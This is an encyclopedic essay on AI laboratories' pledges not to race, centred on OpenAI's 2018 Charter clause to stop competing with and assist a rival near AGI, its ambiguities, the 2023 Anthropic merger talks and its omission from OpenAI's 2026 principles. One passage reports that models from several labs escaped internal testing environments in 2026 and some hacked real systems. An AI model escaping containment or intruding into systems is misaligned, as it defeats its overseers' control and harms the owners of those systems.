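# Pledges by AI labs not to race and what became of them

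## What racing means and what kinds of promise the laboratories made

Pledges not to race are promises by companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to avoid competition that would make their systems less safe. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published the best-known one in 2018, promising to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead. Companies have also said they would stay behind the most capable models, pause when their safeguards were not ready, or slow down if their competitors did the same. Some of these promises appear in formal policies, while others are known only from people who say they heard them. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI's principles of April 2026 no longer include the 2018 promise.

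### How a race could make AI less safe

Competition becomes a race when each developer fears losing so much by coming second that it gives up safety work, or time, to stay ahead. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, described how this could happen among AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Testing a system, studying how people might misuse it and holding it back until the results are in all take time that a rival can use to get ahead. If one company cuts its testing to gain a month, it becomes more likely to finish first and the others become less likely to, so they have a reason to cut their testing too. Once they have all done so, they are in roughly the same order as before, but with riskier systems. Economists call this a collective action problem. Every company would prefer that they all kept testing, but each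 expects to lose if it is the only one that does.

Drug companies also gain by reaching the market early, but they do not generally skip their trials. Askell and colleagues attribute the difference to who bears the losses when a product fails. Regulators, courts and customers make a drug company bear much of the cost of an unsafe product. When they wrote, AI was lightly regulated, buyers had no good way to judge whether a complex model was safe, and much of the harm from a failure would fall on people who had neither built nor bought the system.

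The argument assumes that coming first is an advantage, which may be false. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers often do better, because they can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. They add that a race doesn't need an end point, since companies may compete just to stay ahead. The temptation to hurry is greatest when the gaps between companies are small, and they are small at the frontier, meaning the level of the most capable AI models at a given time. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, as writing that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

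Direct evidence of how people behave in that position is thin. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff, but raised that player's own risk of a setback at the end. The researchers' preregistered predictions were that people would take more care when the maximum risk was higher, and that each person's general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players behaved no more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%.

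Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option when their opponent had chosen it in the previous round. Players who had fallen behind also chose it more often, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns after their predictions had failed, so the findings need further testing. The game also differed from AI development in that players bore the risk of their own unsafe choices, whereas an AI accident could harm many other people.

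Competition does not always make products worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems as things that can change the outcome of competition. At least one laboratory has built its strategy on that possibility.

### The laboratories

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit co-chaired by Sam Altman and Elon Musk. In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) argued that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. Freedom from financial obligations was supposed to make that easier. OpenAI has since restructured into a for-profit, and *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that it removed "safely" from its mission statement when it did so.

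Anthropic dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. Its founders came from OpenAI, and Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela lead it. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains that Anthropic exists because the most serious safety problems may appear only in large, capable models, so people who care about safety need to build such models to study them. It also admits that research done for safety's sake could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. Amodei's answer is what he calls a "race to the top". He explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a careful company that succeeds will pull its rivals towards better practice, because employees, customers and the press will start to ask for it.

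Google DeepMind is the oldest of the group. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with its other main AI research team in 2023. The founders spoke early about the dangers of advanced AI, and press reports at the time of the sale said Google had agreed to set up an ethics board. Musk founded xAI in 2023, after leaving OpenAI. He argued that an AI built to seek the truth about the universe would be safer than its competitors because it would find humanity too interesting to destroy.

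Safe Superintelligence is the youngest of the laboratories. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, started it with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI. The three said their business model would keep safety work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures", as ABC News reported in *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"* (2024). On its website, the company describes a single goal and product, a safe AI system smarter than humans.

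People who had helped found or run OpenAI started three of the other four laboratories. They made a safety argument for each new laboratory, and each one added a competitor. A Reuters report in The Star, *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), suggests the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies.

### Four kinds of promise

The most drastic promise a laboratory can make is to step aside for a rival. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-minded project that came close to artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The promise depends on somebody else's progress and requires nothing of OpenAI until a suitable rival gets close.

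A promise to stay behind the frontier applies all the time, without any triggering condition. The laboratory loses customers whenever it holds back a model that would have been the best on the market. Anthropic behaved this way in 2022. It trained the first version of its model Claude that spring, used it for safety research, and released it only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. People dispute whether the company ever promised to keep doing this.

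A promise to pause depends on the laboratory's own readiness. In March 2023 Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. That September it released its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties more capable models to stronger safeguards. A promise of this kind does not depend on what rivals do unless the laboratory writes in an exception for their actions.

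Finally, a laboratory can offer to slow down if others do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed in September that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The only step he committed Anthropic to take alone was to give outside evaluators continuous access to its work. He wanted other companies to act on pace too, and noted that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government help. A company can sincerely make such an offer and keep working at full speed as long as nobody accepts it.

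The four promises require different things, so a laboratory can break one and keep the rest. A company that releases the world's most capable model with every planned safeguard in place has broken a promise to stay behind the frontier but kept a promise to pause. A company in last place can still break a promise to pause by training its next model before its safeguards are ready. OpenAI's Charter promises to step aside and assist a rival, but a few lines later it states that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have any influence. Critics who accuse OpenAI of breaking its Charter by building the strongest models are therefore mistaken, because the Charter doesn't promise to stay behind the frontier.

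The promises can also conflict. Amodei concedes in his November essay that a race to the top works better for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead "also accelerates the field". On his account, a laboratory that stays well behind is less able to get others to follow its example.

### Training, internal use and release

Promises also differ in which stage of a model's life they cover. The first stage is training. It begins with pretraining, which runs enormous amounts of data through the model to set its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone who steals the weights has the model. Further training then improves the model's alignment, roughly how well it follows people's intentions and values. Next, the laboratory's own staff use the model to write code, run experiments and, increasingly, help build its successor. Release to customers or the public usually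 comes last and brings the risk that outsiders will misuse the model.

An unreleased model can still do damage. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that during the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal testing environments, and that some hacked into real systems.

Anthropic held back the release of Claude in 2022, but it had already trained the model and was using it. A laboratory that did the same today could have the most capable model in the world and still be behind the public frontier, which counts only released models. An agreement to slow the growth of capabilities (what models can do, as opposed to how safely they behave) would need to cover training and internal use as well as release, because a model that helps to build the next one speeds up progress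 whether or not it is released.

It is easy to confuse a delay to a model's training with a delay to its release. In November 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, limited its staff's use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring, and paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Johnson's article presents the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) correctly reports a delay to training, although its headline refers to release.

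### Who can hold a laboratory to its word

How far a laboratory has bound itself depends on what it said and to whom. A published commitment binds it most. OpenAI's Charter uses the words "we commit", and anyone can compare that text with what the company does. If the two don't match, employees can object or resign, and journalists can report it. The law covers only some of these texts. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Investors can also sue a publicly traded company that has misled them, and Anthropic became publicly traded in November 2026. Its shareholders may support a promise to go slowly, since Nolan reports that the shares rose by roughly 7% after the company announced its training delay.

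A published text can also change. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced OpenAI's founding announcement on the day it appeared. In that copy, the founders want AI to be as broadly and evenly distributed "as is possible safely". The sentence on OpenAI's website now ends "as possible".

Outsiders also cannot see whether a laboratory is keeping a promise about training or internal use. The evaluators in Amodei's September proposal are meant to solve this by working inside the company with an employee's access, checking whether it is following its commitments and reporting incidents. That would make a breach much harder to hide, but finding one would not by itself give the evaluators the power to stop it.

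A stated intention binds a company less than a commitment does. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it generally did not publish its capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". A company that states such an intention and later changes its mind has not broken a promise, though critics can still ask when it changed its mind and whether it told anyone.

Only the person who hears a private assurance, such as an investor at dinner or a candidate in a job interview, is in a position to complain about it. That person has little evidence unless a contract or letter records the words. An uncorrected impression is even harder to prove. The company has said nothing false, but it knows that people are relying on a belief about its plans, and it lets them. They have no statement to quote, but they can leave, stop investing, or say publicly that they feel misled.

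People disagree about whether Anthropic promised to stay behind the frontier. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people concerned about AI risk write, has drawn attention to a critic's claim that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. Giving an impression could mean saying so outright in a meeting or keeping quiet while somebody else said it. Either way, the belief would have been useful to the company. Amodei writes in his November essay that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because they knew it for some responsible practice, so any laboratory has a reason not to correct a flattering belief.

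## OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing near AGI

### Where the clause came from

When OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, at least one of its founders thought it was losing badly to Google. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces messages made public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and by OpenAI itself. On 31 January 2018, Musk told his co-founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Co-founder Greg Brockman replied that night with a plan to build custom hardware and a massive data center, and to grow to about 900 staff by the end of 2020. In the same email, he called the moral high ground OpenAI's biggest tool and wrote that, to keep it, OpenAI had to show that it was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race".

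OpenAI expressed the same worry more formally in the Charter, that the last stretch of work on AGI could turn into a race that left too little time for safety. The stop-and-assist clause was meant to prevent this. If OpenAI dropped out near the end, the leading project would have one less competitor and more time to test its system.

Dario Amodei, who then led safety work at OpenAI, argued for the clause, though nobody has established who wrote it. Tech Brew, citing a 2026 New Yorker investigation, reports that Amodei's notes from the time show him advocating a "merge and assist" clause. The notes are his own and he now runs a competitor, but they fit what he did in 2019, when he fought to keep the clause. According to its preface, the Charter drew on two years of work on strategy and on feedback from many people inside and outside OpenAI.

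Sam Altman sent Musk a draft on 2 April. Musk, who had left the board in February, replied "Sounds fine" 51 minutes later. The clause in that draft is nearly identical to the published one, but the definition of AGI differs. The draft defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable "creative work". OpenAI removed the word "creative" before publication, which widened the range of work a system would have to master to count as AGI.

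OpenAI presented the Charter to Congress as binding on itself. Jack Clark, its strategy and communications director, appeared before a House subcommittee on 18 April 2018 and attached the full text to his statement. He called the Charter a document that "commits our own organization" to a set of principles, and said he hoped it would become easier and more acceptable for other private companies to make similar public commitments (Clark 2018, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*).

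### What the words leave open

If "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", OpenAI commits "to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It planned to work out the specifics in case-by-case agreements, and suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The Charter gives no outside body a role, so OpenAI interprets the terms itself.

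"Value-aligned" presumably means sharing the Charter's aims, such as using AGI for everyone's benefit and not concentrating power unduly. That condition may have excluded DeepMind, the most likely candidate. In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had written to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", and that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create one. If they still believed this seven months later, their promise to help did not cover the laboratory they most feared losing to.

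"Safety-conscious" is a lower standard than "safe". It could describe any company with a few safety researchers, or only one that would hold back a finished system until testing was done. In 2018, AI labs had no published safety frameworks that OpenAI could have used to judge a rival. A careless project that came close to AGI would fail the condition, so the clause would leave OpenAI free to race in the most dangerous case, against the developer whose victory it had most reason to fear. There is a case for this exception, since helping a reckless project might make things worse.

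Whether a project "comes close" depends partly on what counts as AGI. "Most economically valuable work" could mean most jobs, most hours worked or most wages paid, and OpenAI didn't say whether physical work counts. A system that did nearly all office work better than people but couldn't wire a house might qualify as AGI by one measure but not another. "Success" is also unclear. A rival might have an 80% chance of building AGI and, if it did, a 50% chance that the result would be safe. It would meet the suggested trigger if success means building AGI, but not if success means building safe AGI, because its chance of doing that would be 40%. OpenAI also offered the trigger only as an example, writing that a typical condition "might be" this one.

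The words "before we do" could mean before OpenAI comes close to AGI or before OpenAI builds it. Under the first reading, the promise doesn't apply if OpenAI comes close first. Under the second, OpenAI could have to stop competing even if it were just behind the rival, level with it or slightly ahead.

"Stop competing" could mean no longer training new models, selling products, or bidding for the same researchers and chips. Read literally, the promise covers only competition with "this project", so OpenAI could keep competing with everyone else. That seems hard to do in practice, since a model trained to beat one company also competes with the others.

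"Assisting" might mean lending safety researchers, handing over computing power, sharing the weights of OpenAI's models, or merging, all of which need the rival's consent. The rival might not want OpenAI's staff inside its buildings, or might suspect OpenAI of trying to learn its secrets. OpenAI could still stop competing without any agreement, but it left the terms of assistance to be negotiated when both sides would have the most to lose. A project with a 60% chance of success within two years also has a 40% chance of being unfinished by then, and the Charter has no rule on whether OpenAI could then resume competing.

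### A rival at 60% or 30%

Suppose a careful laboratory puts its own chance of building AGI within two years at 60%, while OpenAI puts that laboratory's chance at 30%. Only the laboratory's estimate passes the Charter's suggested trigger, and the Charter doesn't specify whose estimate counts. It also doesn't call for averaging the two, which would give 45%, still below the trigger.

Both sides have reasons to bias their estimates. A laboratory that is raising money gains by sounding close to AGI, and OpenAI would give up its business if it agreed. The laboratory has also seen its own unreleased models and OpenAI hasn't, so the 30% may reflect ignorance more than sober judgement. OpenAI itself predicted in the Charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*, found that OpenAI's tax filing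 for 2018 dropped an earlier line about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities". If other laboratories became equally secretive, nobody could estimate another laboratory's progress well.

If OpenAI puts the laboratory's chance of success at 30%, it may keep competing. It doesn't have to ask the laboratory for evidence, commission an outside forecast or publish its own estimate. It may also step aside at 30%, because the promise gives only a typical trigger. It would break its word if it privately put the chance at 60%, accepted that the laboratory was value-aligned, safety-conscious and behind nobody, and kept racing. An outsider would struggle to prove that this had happened.

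Now suppose OpenAI accepts the 60% but thinks its own chance is 70%. Both figures can be above 50% because two companies can build AGI in the same two years. If "before we do" means before OpenAI has built AGI, OpenAI must step aside for a project that it believes is behind. If the other laboratory had made the same promise, each would have to step aside for the other. OpenAI probably didn't intend this. But if its promise lapses as soon as OpenAI is close too, it does nothing to prevent a race between two laboratories that are both close to AGI and about even, which is the race Brockman had described in January.

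### Leading and giving way

OpenAI argued in the Charter that it needed cutting-edge capabilities because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". This is logically consistent with the promise to step aside, since OpenAI can try to lead while AGI is distant and give way if somebody else gets close first. Leading would make the promise more useful, because a company at the frontier has better researchers to lend and a better idea of how close others are. The Charter's opening also allows for stepping aside, since OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work "aids others" to build safe and beneficial AGI.

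The demand for technical leadership gives OpenAI incentives that work against its promise to step aside. The better it does at staying on the cutting edge, the less likely it is to face a project ahead of it, so it might never have to keep the promise. Its efforts to stay there also push others to hurry. If a rival did get ahead, OpenAI would have to tell its staff and funders that it was stopping, after years of hiring and raising money in order to win.

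In 2018 the promise seemed unlikely to take effect soon. Brockman wrote in a January email that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might arrive within ten years, so OpenAI gave up little by offering a two-year trigger. But on 23 April, weeks after the Charter came out, Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis relayed news from Altman that the rapid progress of OpenAI's system for playing the video game Dota was apparently making colleagues worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought.

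### What investors had to accept

When OpenAI created a for-profit company in March 2019, it had to tell investors that stepping aside for a rival would cost them money. It wrote in its announcement that, as described in its Charter, it was "willing to merge with a value-aligned organization", even if investors received less or nothing as a result. The Charter doesn't mention merging. OpenAI had also changed "We commit" to "we are willing" and dropped the condition that the other organisation be safety-conscious, though it had now put the cost to investors in writing.

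OpenAI built some protection for the promise into its structure. According to the draft announcement that Altman sent Musk, all investors and employees signed agreements that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even at the expense of their financial stake. Only directors with no stake could vote when investors' interests and the mission might conflict. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and anything above that belonged to the nonprofit. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* quotes a later operating agreement under which the Charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

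These terms made it easier for directors to stop competing if they chose to, because investors had agreed in advance that they might lose money as a result. The terms did not let a rival or a member of the public force the directors to stop. The cap on returns also did little to discourage competing while returns were far below it, because investors would still lose every dollar OpenAI gave up.

Within months, people inside the company were fighting over the clause. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI #16* quotes the New Yorker's account of OpenAI's negotiations with Microsoft over an investment. Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands, with preserving the clause at the top, and Altman agreed to it. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger by OpenAI. He recalled thinking that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed".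 By this account, Altman denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud and had a colleague confirm it. Altman says he doesn't remember this.

How much the veto weakened the promise depends on what "assisting" means. The veto would have let Microsoft block a merger between OpenAI and a rival. OpenAI had said publicly in March that it was willing to merge, and its board would discuss a merger with Anthropic in November 2023. A veto over mergers would not by itself have stopped OpenAI from halting its own work or sending researchers to help a rival. Amodei's estimate of 80% makes sense only if merging was the main part of the promise, as he seems to have thought.

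OpenAI was still citing the clause publicly in February 2023, when *Planning for AGI and beyond* listed it among the ways the company had tried to align its incentives with a good outcome, alongside the cap on returns and the nonprofit's control of the company. The wording had softened again, to "assisting other organizations to advance safety instead of racing with them". Helping another company with safety is a smaller commitment than helping it build AGI, and OpenAI could do it while continuing to build AGI itself. "Instead of racing" still implied that OpenAI would stop competing, but the essay gave no trigger or date.

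The same essay proposed other ways to avoid a race. OpenAI thought it might become important for the most advanced laboratories to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models, and expected that coordination "to slow down at critical junctures" would matter. It also wrote that it would significantly change its plans for releasing models if the balance of benefits and dangers shifted, and named "accelerating an unsafe race" as one of the dangers. This goes further than the Charter in that it applies when OpenAI is ahead.

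In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees offered a brief in support of Musk's lawsuit, opposing OpenAI's plan to move control from the nonprofit to a for-profit corporation. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* quotes their argument that OpenAI "can no longer credibly commit" to the promise under that plan, because shareholders would want the company to "race ahead to catch up" if it fell behind. One of the twelve, the researcher Todor Markov, said in a declaration that OpenAI had used its Charter as a "smokescreen" to attract idealistic staff while it pursued growth.

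*Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v OpenAI* reports that the court refused to accept the brief because it made factual assertions and didn't help with the legal questions at hand. KTVU's *Live updates* reports that the court dismissed Musk's claims in 2026, after an advisory jury had sided with OpenAI. OpenAI also changed the plan the former employees had objected to. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company under the arrangement announced in October 2025. But the cap is gone, and stockholders now share proportionally in any increase in the company's value, so stepping aside for a rival would cost them potentially unlimited gains.

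### GPT-4 and the risk of acceleration

OpenAI cited the clause again in March 2023, when it released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's risks and OpenAI's precautions, discusses "acceleration risk", the risk that racing could lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner. It gives this as one reason OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before the launch, and it quotes the stop-and-assist clause in a footnote as evidence that OpenAI had long been concerned about racing.

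OpenAI also recruited forecasters, chosen for their record in prediction contests, and asked how changes to the timing, publicity and sales method of GPT-4's launch would affect concrete signs of acceleration. They predicted that waiting a further six months would reduce acceleration, as would a quieter announcement than the one for GPT-3, its 2020 predecessor. OpenAI added that, in its recent experience, quiet publicity does less good when a model gives ordinary users something new that they can easily try. A separate evaluation found that GPT-4's international effect would most likely come through increased demand for competing products in other countries.

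The forecasters predicted what would reduce acceleration. The system card doesn't report that they recommended a delay, though people sometimes describe their findings as advice that OpenAI ignored. It also gives no figure for how much difference six months would have made. A longer delay would have had drawbacks too, since OpenAI believed it learned about risks by deploying models. OpenAI described the launch as a balance between limiting risk, enabling good uses and learning from deployment, and it called its forecasting method experimental. Still, OpenAI had identified racing as a danger, paid for predictions about how to lessen it, and then launched without the additional six months, for reasons the card doesn't give.

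The clause in the footnote did not apply to that decision, because it covers cases where another project comes close to AGI first, and in March 2023 other companies were trying to catch up with OpenAI. OpenAI did choose to delay the release by six months, but the Charter had never required that kind of delay.

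## Whether OpenAI's promise was ever triggered, and its absence from the 2026 principles

In November 2023, OpenAI's directors talked to Anthropic about merging the two companies. This is the closest OpenAI is known to have come to joining a rival. The directors began the talks because they had just fired Sam Altman and needed somebody to run OpenAI.

### The merger talks of November 2023

The board removed Altman on Friday 17 November. Four of its six members made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever had been considering removing Altman for at least a year. He had written the outside directors a 52-page memo at their request, and began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He testified to all this in October 2025, in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against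 OpenAI. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* is also the main first-hand account of the merger talks.

The directors appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and expected her to steady the company. Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, a summary of testimony from the 2026 trial, reports that the entire executive team was threatening to resign and that Murati became unwilling to stay in the job. The directors then turned to more extreme options, including a merger that would have put Dario Amodei in charge of OpenAI.

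Sutskever recalled that the talks took place on the Saturday or Sunday. Toner told the other directors on a call that there was a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The directors then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited by the idea but raised practical difficulties. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal, but he said the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. He said the discussions lasted "extremely briefly".

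He said he did not know whether Toner had first contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had first contacted Toner. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* wrongly reports that he identified Toner as the person who suggested the merger. The article also quotes Toner's response on social media, in which she denied that she had made the call with Anthropic happen and disagreed with his recollection that the other directors supported a merger.

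At the trial, Toner called making Amodei chief executive "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*. That is compatible with her denial, since she could have considered the option without supporting it. It may also explain the disagreement, because Sutskever was so opposed to a merger that a colleague who was merely willing to discuss one could have seemed supportive to him.

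His testimony has other limits. He was recalling a chaotic weekend almost two years later, in response to questions from OpenAI's lawyer. The lawyer had just asked him about Toner's links to people at Anthropic and about an article in which, as he remembered it, she had praised Anthropic. OpenAI may have wanted to show that a director sympathetic to a competitor had tried to hand OpenAI over to it. Sutskever also had a stake in OpenAI, which he valued at about $7 billion at the trial on 11 May 2026, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Still, he readily admitted what he didn't know, and in court he confirmed that the talks had happened.

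Nobody has publicly established why the merger talks failed. Sutskever said that Anthropic had raised "practical obstacles" but that he didn't know what they were. Marketing AI Institute suggests they were the two companies' agreements with investors, which is a reasonable guess. In 2019, according to Amodei, Microsoft obtained the power to block an OpenAI merger. Anthropic had taken money from Google and Amazon, Microsoft's main competitors in cloud computing, so all three would have had reason to object.

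A merger could also have left Anthropic with a company that had no staff. By Monday, most of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023) reported that day, in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, that Sutskever had signed it too and said he deeply regretted his part in the firing. Altman returned within the week, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

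### Why the talks did not test the clause

The directors did not fire Altman over a competitor getting close to AGI, although a merger between OpenAI and a safety-minded rival would look like the promise being carried out, since OpenAI had described it in 2019 as a willingness to merge. Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the decision was about a lack of trust and not about AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). She testified similarly in 2026, describing a "pattern of behavior" that raised issues of honesty and candor, as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*.

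Anthropic also didn't meet the conditions, because OpenAI still had the stronger model in November 2023. Sutskever did not mention the Charter when he described the talks, and nothing in his account suggests that anyone estimated Anthropic's chance of building AGI within two years. The proposal also wouldn't have required OpenAI to stop its work. Anthropic's leaders would have taken over a larger company, which could have kept building the most capable models in the world.

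One exchange that week came close to the reasoning behind the clause. Sutskever recalled that executives warned the directors at a meeting that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent. Under the Charter, others could fulfil OpenAI's mission with its help, so in principle the mission could outlive the company. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, but that these were not among them. Toner told the Journal that the aim of firing Altman had been to strengthen OpenAI, so she does not seem to have been planning for its end.

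The episode matters mainly because it showed how hard the promise would be to keep. The 2019 structure relied on directors with no financial stake, and in 2023 such directors lost their power within days of using it. They could dismiss a chief executive and open talks with a rival, but they couldn't make the staff go along. Microsoft had offered to take Altman, Greg Brockman and other employees into a new subsidiary, as Reuters reports, so OpenAI's researchers could have continued the same work there.

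A board that stepped aside for a rival would run the same risk. The researchers it had meant to lend to the rival could instead join another competitor that had never made such a promise, and continue the race there. Sutskever testified that he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's removal, but a future board would know that they might.

### The argument that OpenAI must now step aside

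By 2026, Anthropic was no longer obviously behind, and critics argued that OpenAI's promise had been triggered. They reasoned that Anthropic is value-aligned and safety-conscious, close to AGI, and ahead of OpenAI. If all of this is true, the promise requires OpenAI to stop competing with Anthropic and start assisting it. The critics appeal to statements by OpenAI's own leaders. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, part of a campaign to hold OpenAI to its charitable purpose, quotes Brockman: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

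Anthropic has a good claim to be safety-conscious, given its Responsible Scaling Policy and its training delay of November 2026. Its models were among those that escaped from testing that summer, but so were OpenAI's, so it would be awkward for OpenAI to call Anthropic careless for that reason.

It is harder to say whether Anthropic shares OpenAI's values. In February 2026, after Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials mocking advertising in chatbots, Altman called it an "authoritarian" company that wanted to control what people did with AI. The two companies also disagreed that month about military work. Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unfettered access to its AI for the military, and the government labelled it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Department of War on 28 February (Desmarais, 2026, *OpenAI just changed its principles*).

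OpenAI could therefore deny in good faith that Anthropic is value-aligned. But if "value-aligned" required agreement with OpenAI about advertising, customers and the military, no competitor would qualify and the promise would never apply. A better test is whether Anthropic wants AGI to benefit everyone and would avoid using it to gain power. Judging by its stated aims, Anthropic probably passes, though nobody can be sure how a company would behave once it had AGI.

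The companies' own forecasts support the claim that AGI is close. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. That was less than two years away, so if Anthropic was talking about its own systems and believed its forecast, it had already met the Charter's suggested trigger of a better-than-even chance within two years. Altman had written that January that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, so he can't easily reply that AGI is too distant to worry about.

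This reasoning has gaps, though. Anthropic was forecasting that such systems would exist, not that it would build them. Its "powerful AI" also differs from AGI as the Charter defines it. A system could outdo Nobel Prize winners at research without outperforming people at most economically valuable work, if physical work counts. Forecasts by company leaders are also weak evidence. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) includes a March 2026 post in which Musk predicted that the carmaker Tesla would be one of the companies to make AGI.

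The claim that Anthropic is ahead has the least support. The best evidence for it comes from April 2026, when Anthropic announced a more powerful model called Mythos. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Tells Investors It Has Computing Advantage Over Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI then sent some investors a note arguing that its early spending on computing power gave it an advantage. Sending the note may suggest that OpenAI did not feel comfortably ahead. But the note was about computing capacity, which affects who will lead next year as much as who leads now, and OpenAI claimed to have more of it.

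Any lead was probably short. Even Amodei, who had reason to advertise one, put the usual gap between the leading American companies at a few months at most, and Anthropic's delays in November gave competitors time to catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic both use their newest models internally for a while before releasing them, so comparing released models doesn't show which company is closer to AGI. Financial comparisons are even less useful. Desmarais reports that investors valued Anthropic at $800 billion in April 2026, on a par with OpenAI, but a company can reach that value by selling more subscriptions without getting closer to AGI.

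The critics' argument may hold even if Anthropic isn't ahead. Their case is much stronger if "before we do" means before OpenAI has built AGI. But on that reading, two laboratories with the same promise would each have to give way to the other, so OpenAI probably didn't intend that meaning.

OpenAI's best reply is that helping Anthropic to reach AGI would combine the staff, computing power and knowledge of two of the largest laboratories, when the Charter also commits OpenAI to avoid concentrating power unduly. Google and companies in other countries would still be racing, so Anthropic might gain no extra time for safety work. In that case, OpenAI would have given up its influence for nothing.

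That is a serious objection to stepping aside, but OpenAI could have made most of it in 2018. It knew then that it had several competitors, since it was worried about losing to Google, and it made the promise anyway. Fewer competitors might still mean less pressure to hurry. OpenAI has a stronger case when it disputes that Anthropic is ahead. The public evidence doesn't show that the trigger has been met, but it comes close enough that a company that took the promise seriously would be expected to publish its own assessment. OpenAI does not appear to have done so.

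### The principles of April 2026

OpenAI published new principles on 26 April 2026, a little over two weeks after Bloomberg reported on OpenAI's note to investors. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) lists five: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It does not mention the Charter or the promise to stop competing, and it gives no rule for what OpenAI should do if a competitor gets ahead.

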